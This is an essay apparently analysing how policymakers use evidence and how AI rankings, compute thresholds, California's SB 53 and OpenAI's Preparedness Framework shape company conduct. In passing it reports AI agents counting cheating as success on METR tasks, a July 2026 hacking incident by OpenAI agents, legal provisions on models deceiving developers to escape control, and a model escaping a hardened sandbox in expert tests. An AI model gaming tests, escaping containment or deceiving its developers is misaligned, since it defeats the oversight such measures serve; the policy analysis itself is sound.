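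The clearest case of research changing policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in a study covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, the researchers told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. This is instrumental use in Weiss's sense, and the conditions were close to those she thought necessary. The letters were simple and effective, and mayors had the authority to send them. Nearly all the municipalities also had a use for the finding, since over 90% raised taxes locally, according to a research brief from Columbia Business School.

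In the other experiment, 900 officials from 657 municipalities could pay to see the results of a study of an early childhood programme. They were willing to pay about $36 on average, and they tended to revise their beliefs after seeing the results.

Party loyalty need not stop policymakers from responding to evidence. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), the political scientist Nathan Lee presented American state and local policymakers with expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings would be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Policymakers moved both their beliefs and their policy preferences toward the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. This is somewhat encouraging for AI evaluators, but Lee used findings on which experts largely agreed, and few results about AI risk have that status.

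Good evidence often goes unused, even by the people who paid for it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities, most of them small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent, because staff could then simply keep sending the new version. If AI policy works the same way, a test result is most likely to be used when it feeds into something an agency already does, such as a purchasing check or a routine security review.

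### Size matters more than method

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) later studied what officials look for in evidence. In *What policymakers want*, they asked 1,713 employees of American cities and counties to compare pairs of hypothetical programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and to say which, if either, they would recommend. A table described each programme on 15 points, including its effect, its cost and how researchers had evaluated it, and the details varied at random.

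| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable political context instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Existing processes that the programme could use, instead of none | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 |
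| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

Officials cared a great deal about the size of an effect and hardly at all about the strength of the evidence for it. They gave large effects the same weight whether the evidence came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. Part of the reason may be what Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. Officials rated an otherwise identical study as more credible when it reported a large effect.

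The study has limits. Only 0.7% of the people emailed took part, only 2.5% of those who did held elected office, and participants chose between imaginary programmes, so their choices had no real consequences. But if officials read AI measures in the same way, a halo effect would lead them to trust a dramatic result more than a modest, well-measured one. That could be serious, because the most dramatic AI results are sometimes the least reliable. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended on counting cheating as success.

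Wording also affected officials' recommendations. In the housing version, the city's eviction rate was 6%, and the rates of similar cities had a standard deviation of three percentage points. A programme that lowered the rate to 4.5% could be described as cutting it by half a standard deviation, by 1.5 percentage points or by 25%. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the description gave a percentage change than when it used either of the other forms. If an AI company's new safeguard reduced harmful answers from 2% of dangerous requests to 1%, the company could benefit from saying that it had halved them, while a critic could describe the same change as a fall of one percentage point. If a standard procedure specifies how to calculate a score but not how to express it, whoever publishes the result can choose the form.

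In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville had earlier found that officials also pay too little attention to uncertainty. They asked policymakers for estimates before and after showing them results from evaluations of development programmes. The policymakers responded too little to the width of the confidence interval, which Vivalt and Coville call "variance neglect". Someone with this habit would treat METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 much the same whether the interval was 11 to 13 hours or 5 to 66.

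The Brazilian mayors seem to contradict this, because they valued studies with larger samples more highly. The results may differ because the mayors faced a different kind of decision. Vivalt and Coville point out in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (2025) that looking for evidence and weighing it when choosing a programme are separate activities. A mayor deciding which study to pay for has reason to ask how good each one is, while an official comparing two programmes on 15 points may look only for the biggest benefit.

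Officials can also misread a clear figure when it conflicts with their politics. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on public service performance. The politicians tended to read the figures in line with their existing attitudes, for example towards private providers. Giving them more evidence strengthened this tendency, apparently because it gave them more material for argument. The American policymakers in Lee's study did much better, perhaps because he told them what experts had concluded instead of asking them to work it out. If that is the reason, an evaluator who wants to reach a divided parliament should state the conclusion plainly and put most of the supporting scores in an appendix.

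### What comparison adds

The case for standardising AI measures depends partly on the claim that officials respond more sensibly when they can compare systems in the same units. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell tested this idea using government programmes, with 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Most held senior posts, and all produced, interpreted or acted on evidence in their jobs.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, showed each official six hypothetical programmes. Each description stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an earlier step towards it. For each one, the official chose the highest cost at which it would be worth funding, from a list ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

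The three facts combine into one measure of impact. Suppose a programme reaches a million people, makes 10% of them more likely to take a first step such as clicking on an advertisement for a health group, and has effects that last a year. If one in 100 of those who click goes on to join the group, the impact is

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years

Toma and Bell varied the facts about each programme at random so that the best version had 1,000 times the impact of the worst. They estimated the elasticity of officials' valuations, which measures how strongly those valuations respond to impact. If the elasticity is e, a programme with x times the impact is worth x^e times as much to the official, so value rises in proportion to impact when e is 1 and does not change with impact when e is 0.

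The officials' elasticity was 0.33. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the government unit that ran the survey, says this means that doubling a programme's impact raised its value by 33%. Because Toma and Bell used logarithms, the increase is closer to 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). A programme that did 1,000 times as much good was worth only about ten times as much to the officials.

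Toma and Bell also tried two ways of making the comparison easier. In some cases, officials saw a strong and a weak version of the same programme side by side. In others, a calculator showed the annual cost per person helped beside each possible price. At a price of $3 million, the programme in the example above would cost $3,000 per person. The calculator added no information, since officials could have worked out the figure themselves.

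| How officials saw the programme | Elasticity | Value they would give to 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | about 10 times as much |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | about 40 times as much |
| Beside another version | 0.59 | about 60 times as much |

Both aids had a clear effect, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. They worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of weak programmes, which had looked quite good on their own. Some of the original insensitivity may reflect what officials wanted, since launching any programme can help a career. But preferences can't explain why the answers changed when only the layout changed. With the calculator, 46% of officials also reported more certainty in their judgments, while 13% reported less.

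Officials who had used one of the aids were no more sensitive to impact when they later judged a programme without it. This favours building comparisons into the documents officials use, since a training course in reading evidence may not have a lasting effect. Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, whose elasticity began at 0.21 and doubled with either aid. Using both aids together roughly doubled that gain.

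This is the best experimental support for the claim that a standard measure can improve a decision without adding any facts. If comparison works for AI as it did for these programmes, it may help officials mostly by showing them which systems are not especially dangerous, so they can spend their time on the more dangerous ones. Campaigners rarely mention this benefit.

Toma and Bell gave officials an easier task than judging AI, because they told them to assume that each programme would work exactly as described. Officials therefore didn't have to ask whether the numbers were right. Spohn and colleagues also showed programmes side by side, but varied the quality of the evidence, and officials largely ignored the differences. Comparison seems to make people respond more to the figures they see, including unreliable ones. An agency that publishes AI scores in a comparison table therefore has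 a greater duty to leave out scores it doesn't trust.

The calculator also depended on knowing how one outcome leads to another, such as how many people who click on an advertisement go on to join a group. AI evaluators seldom have equivalent figures. For example, nobody knows how many successful cyberattacks follow when a model's time horizon rises from two hours to twelve. Even when the links were known, officials in the side-by-side condition had some difficulty judging the size of impacts. They easily recognised the stronger programme but distinguished much less between weaker ones whose impacts differed by factors of ten or more.

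### What policy staff want from AI tests

Many officials feel they know too little to judge AI policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT was released between the surveys. They can't prove that it caused the change, but an 18-point rise is large compared with the effects of most messages tested in experiments. Officials could form a view about regulation from using or hearing about a new product without feeling ready to decide what the rules should be.

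Existing AI benchmarks do not seem to fill this gap. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy, Anka Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Researchers generally considered benchmarks suitable for tracking progress, but people who worked on policy or commercial products often found them inadequate for important decisions. They saw the scores as a sign of which model was better, but complained that many benchmarks had unclear goals and did not reflect real use. With so few interviews spread over three kinds of work, the study can't show how common these complaints are, but they fit Toma and Bell's results well. A benchmark lets an official compare two models, but it has no equivalent of the calculator, which turned the facts about a programme into a cost per person.

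Kevin Wei, who works on AI evaluations at the research organisation RAND, gives evaluators similar advice in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk in Washington. He complains that many evaluations "just spit out a number". He recommends connecting the result to a specific account of how harm could happen, a threshold above which the risk is too high, and something the policymaker can do, such as tightening export controls. The threshold matters because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the previous one. If officials compare each release only with the one before, they may never notice how much the risk has risen overall.

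Wei also describes a trade-off between cost and realism. Multiple-choice tests are cheap but have little in common with what an attacker would do. Questions that require a written answer are a little more realistic, and long tasks, in which a model has to complete many steps towards a goal, are more realistic still. The most realistic and expensive option is usually a randomised trial that measures how much access to a model helps people do something dangerous. RAND's team also tries to run many tests on many models, because policymakers want an overview more than a comparison of two or three systems. Trials on people are harder to afford at that scale, so the results that are easiest to compare will tend to come from the least realistic tests.

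Wei says policymakers may have only a minute to read the result, so each RAND report begins with a summary they can skim. The summary also has to cover what they can do about the problem, which researchers often leave out. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to classify nearly 16,000 research documents and found that about 88% described the evaluation method, while only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. Officials in their experiment cared much more about cost and politics than about method. An evaluator could supply this information without changing the test, for instance by stating which agency has the power to act on the result and what acting would cost.

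Wei suggests choosing what to test partly by which capabilities would move policymakers to act, even if others are more worrying. This should make the results more useful to current officials. It could also mean that nobody measures the dangers officials haven't yet thought about, and Yu and colleagues' review suggests that evaluators already give these little attention.

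## How public rankings put pressure on companies and governments

The officials in Toma and Bell's experiment compared programmes in private, so the result embarrassed nobody. The governments or companies at the bottom of a public ranking can see it, and so can everyone whose opinion matters to them.

Public rankings put pressure on companies and governments in four steps. An organisation scores many of them on one scale, and the press reports the order. Investors, voters or rivals then think less of those near the bottom. To avoid this, a low-ranked government or company either changes its conduct or finds a way to raise its score without doing so. The third step, the loss of reputation, does not have to happen, since a minister who believes that investors read the ranking has a reason to act even if they do not.

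The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons describe the effect of public rankings on governments as social pressure. Their paper *Politics by Number* (2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers by how they deal with it. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on its watch list. Social pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier.

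### The World Bank keeps score

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index rewarded countries for making it quicker and cheaper to start a company, get a construction permit or enforce a contract. According to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the index grew to combine ten indicators and cover 190 countries. The Bank had no explicit authority over business regulation. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that it deliberately used the ranking to gain influence in this area. They quote a 2005 staff paper as saying that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

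The World Bank had published the underlying data since 2001 but did not rank countries at first, so the effect of the ranking can be studied separately from that of the data. Doshi and colleagues found that countries reduced the time and cost of starting a business once the rankings were public. This is a correlation, and deregulation was popular at the time, but it suggests that governments cared about their rank as well as the underlying figures.

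Governments spoke publicly as if they cared about their rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. In 2006, Azerbaijan's president called his country's rank "unacceptable" and sent a working group to the Bank to design reforms. Doshi and colleagues collected English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of those countries, an official had publicly committed to a particular rank. Russia, which ranked 120th in 2011, aimed to reach 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018.

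By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose 11 places while the others fell 13. (With normalised ranks, they rose 10 and the others fell 5.) The others were reforming too, but a country can improve and still lose places to countries that improve faster. A ranking therefore keeps pressure on a government that would already have met a fixed standard. But the committees may have caused only part of the difference. Governments that cared about the index were probably more likely to set up a committee, and Doshi and colleagues had no record of when each committee began.

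Ministers had some reason to hope that a better rank would attract investment. A survey experiment by Doshi and colleagues found that a country's rank affected how professional investors judged opportunities there. Some aid also depended on the index, since the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used parts of it in awarding funds.

### Learning to serve the score

Countries with reform committees gained about 1.03 places in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking for each reform, compared with 0.55 for other countries. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms strategically. These reforms may still have helped businesses, but the index mainly measured formal rules. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared it with the Bank's surveys of firms and found large differences. Some firms in countries that ranked poorly for construction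 permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked well. A government could therefore climb the ranking by rewriting a law that officials seldom followed.

American law schools did similar things to improve their ranking in the magazine US News & World Report. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school employees for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). The magazine counted the test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes. It also counted employed graduates, so some schools gave their own graduates temporary jobs. Schools spent more on scholarships for high-scoring applicants, which left less for students in financial need.

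Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can reinforce itself. Part of a school's score came from a survey in which academics and lawyers rated schools' reputations. Most knew little about more than a handful of schools, so they could rely on the previous year's ranking. A small and perhaps accidental difference in one year's ranking could then become a real difference in reputation, applicants and money.

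Companies and governments may also put pressure on the organisation that ranks them. The World Bank paused its Doing Business index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and concluded that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role. The index's replacement, Business Ready, surveys firms as well as studying the law, and publishes no overall ranking. This should reduce the pressure on the Bank's staff, though it will probably also reduce the pressure on governments.

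### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. In the first edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," said Tegmark, who heads the institute, in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

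The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, written safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable systems, governance, and openness. The institute's staff compile the evidence, and seven outside experts give the companies letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the grades to numbers, with 4 for an A and 2 for a C, and averages them.

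| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of these grades depend on tiny differences. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index lists its grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. If three experts graded a domain and two of them had marked OpenAI one step higher, its overall score would have been about 0.03 higher, enough for a C+.

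Each expert also decides how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence but, unlike with METR's time horizon, can't recalculate the grade. The index is therefore more like a well-organised survey of expert opinion than a test.

The press does report the rankings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the leading companies' grades and noted that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. For the previous edition, the headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) described the grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as some of the worst possible. All three had a D overall, so the headline was perhaps based on their marks in particular domains. But nobody seems to have shown that investors or customers treat a company differently because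 of its grade, so the third step of the mechanism is still in doubt for AI.

Evidence for the fourth step is also weak. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more evaluations. But Meta was one of five companies that published or updated such frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Those deadlines would explain Meta's changes at least as well as a wish for a better grade.

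A company's grade can also change when its practices do not. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks for conduct that earlier editions had not counted. xAI returned the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators. The experts also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors.

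Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so a company can lose marks for safety because it disagrees with the institute on policy. Trade unions had a similar complaint about the World Bank's index, which treated deregulation as an improvement and ignored the effects on workers.

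The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. A company could therefore gain marks by publishing a policy it already had, or one it doesn't follow. The index partly guards against this by scoring a company's treatment of whistleblowers separately from its written policy. For example, the experts found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

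The index seems to have done little to restrain the leading companies where safety is expensive. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. The experts are supposed to grade against absolute standards, but the press reports the ranking, which hardly changes when all the leaders weaken their promises together. The companies might have weakened their promises more without the index, though there is no evidence of that.

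### Points for disclosure

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index claims to measure only disclosure. Its researchers give a company one point, up to a total of 100, for each kind of information it publishes about matters such as its training data, energy use or risk tests. A company that publishes more just to raise its score is still making the change the index is meant to encourage.

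The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes much of the rise to new disclosure. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. The 14 that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures are the clearest documented response by AI companies to a ranking, although some took little effort to provide. Several companies, for example, simply clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

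A more valuable change is in what companies disclose about the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their weights, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of the change.

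The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Some also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions the new criteria in its text, but a reader who sees only the title would think that companies had simply become more secretive.

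Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies submitted reports for the 2025 index, so the researchers had to search for information on the other six themselves. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall in scores came from harder questions. METR made a similar adjustment in January 2026, when it recalculated the time horizons of older models with its new tasks.

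A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into responding to the researchers. In 2025, they sent each company its provisional score and invited a response. The companies clarified, corrected or added information on about 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

The largest AI companies do not seem to compete for first place. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM came first with 95 points, and the top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask for documentation that ordinary chatbot users never read.

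Disclosure about training data has stayed poor through all three editions of the index. In 2025, companies earned on average 15% of the points for describing the size, languages and other properties of their data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason. A company that lists its sources may help the people suing it, and a few extra points on the index do little to offset that risk.

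A ranking from a small organisation can influence much larger ones. In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), the political scientists Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver studied the Aid Transparency Index, which a small British charity, Publish What You Fund, uses to rank aid donors by how much they disclose. They compared donors' transparency before and after the index covered them and conducted more than 150 interviews. They found that the index influenced donors mainly through professional norms, learning and peer pressure among the people who ran the agencies, and depended less on public outrage. If AI companies work the same way, the most important readers of a safety ranking may be the companies' own employees, who can ask why a rival publishes something their company keeps secret.

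### Can a trend become a target?

A published measure can also encourage competition in the thing its publishers worry about. The critic who compared METR's time-horizon graph to Moore's law feared this effect.

Moore's law came true partly because the chip industry planned around it. A new generation of chips requires machines, chemicals and design software from many firms, and a supplier gains little by being ready years before the others. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what chipmakers would need and when, on a schedule close to Moore's. Each firm could invest because it expected the others to keep up. Carver Mead, the engineer who popularised the name "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that the law was really about human activity and what people are "allowed to believe".

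METR's graph can't coordinate an industry's plans, because a chipmaker or a power company can't work out what to build from a time horizon of 12 hours. The graph could still speed up development through rivalry, if a laboratory spent more on training because it saw a competitor above the trend line.

The trend began before the graph was published, and METR's original paper had already noted that progress seemed to have accelerated in 2024, so the graph can't have started the trend or the acceleration. One reply to the critic also appeals to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used in training, and hold whatever anyone believes. This argument is weaker because a scaling law predicts what a company will get for a given amount of computing power, but people decide how much to buy, and they buy more when they expect it to be profitable.

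AI companies have better reasons for such expectations than METR's graph, though. They see their own models' results before outsiders do, and they know how fast their sales are growing. Training and investment would probably have followed much the same path without the graph. A stronger test of its influence would be whether, after March 2025, models improved faster on the kinds of task METR charts than on equally profitable tasks that nobody charts. Finding comparable uncharted tasks would be difficult, because METR mostly measures software work, which AI companies already had plenty of reasons to automate.

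## What happens when a measure is written into a rule

A threshold is a measured level at which a law or company policy requires action, such as notifying a regulator, running more tests or halting development. A company can ignore a D in a public ranking, but in principle it can't ignore a threshold. Speed limits work well because police can measure a car's speed accurately, drivers can't change the limit, and those who exceed it pay a fine. With AI, the measurement is often uncertain, a company can sometimes change the threshold that binds it, and crossing the threshold may have no consequence.

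Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 10 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the law would have to specify how to treat the uncertainty. If it applied only when the whole interval was above 10 hours, it would not cover Claude Opus 4.6, and less precise tests would help companies avoid the requirement. If it applied when any part of the interval was above 10 hours, it would cover many models whose true time horizon was below the limit.

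### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but laws in California and New York still use the same figure.

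Engineers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the American one.

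Compute measures the scale of training rather than the danger of a model, but it has practical advantages over an evaluation. A company knows its compute budget before training starts, so duties can apply early. The figure depends on how many chips ran for how long, which is hard to fake. An evaluation needs a working model, and its result depends on how hard the testers try, so a company could stay below a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly. A compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, few of which can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

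The European law uses it in roughly this way. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the company has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold, taking account of test results and the number of users. The crude threshold therefore mainly determines which companies have to assess their models more carefully, and a company caught by mistake loses little more than the cost of some paperwork and tests.

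Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake, and it is likely to happen more often under compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. By the same formula, training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025, the Chinese company released a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds. Because a fixed threshold can go out of date, changing it doesn't always weaken the rule.

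### California's first year

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, objecting in part that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill. The two bills differ mainly in the duties they place on companies. The vetoed bill would have required companies to be able to shut down their models and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 grew out of advice from experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents it as a transparency law.

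The law's main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* ("Backed by Anthropic"), companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, a written account of how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires a public report before the release of a new frontier model. Companies must tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

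SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which companies it covers, but lets those companies set their own thresholds for danger. A large developer must describe its danger thresholds in a framework and follow that framework, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore be penalised for breaking a commitment but not for replacing it with a weaker one, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. The Future of Life Institute complains that some frameworks still lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes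 decisions.

The first year provides more evidence of the law's spread than of its effect on AI companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, but California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The state's emergency office doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

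The summary may also leave out many incidents. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. The July 2026 hacking by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody and began in a test, doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds.

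California added to the law before seeing results. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills regulating AI auditors, though companies still don't have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November, the state published recommendations that include safety and security standards for developers, Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

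### OpenAI's Critical level

Company thresholds apply to capabilities directly and can require much more than a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

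These thresholds are mostly defined in words rather than numbers. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The Critical level for self-improvement has a clearer alternative test: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

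The framework faced its first test at the Critical level in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system. The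 decision to rate Astra Critical probably depended heavily on the experts' tests, because a perfect score could not settle the matter when the model might have seen some of the answers.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. After training, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other filters behind it. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, limiting its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planning to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even when it is unrelated to security. The threshold thus seems to have delayed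 OpenAI and annoyed some customers, a greater practical effect than most AI measures have had.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. The company paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August. But it attributes the two-week pause to the hacking in July, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI also announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, so officially Astra was never a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The delay in August suggests that OpenAI acted on the warning before it had to. Even so, a company that decides when a threshold has been crossed can delay that decision until it is ready to comply.

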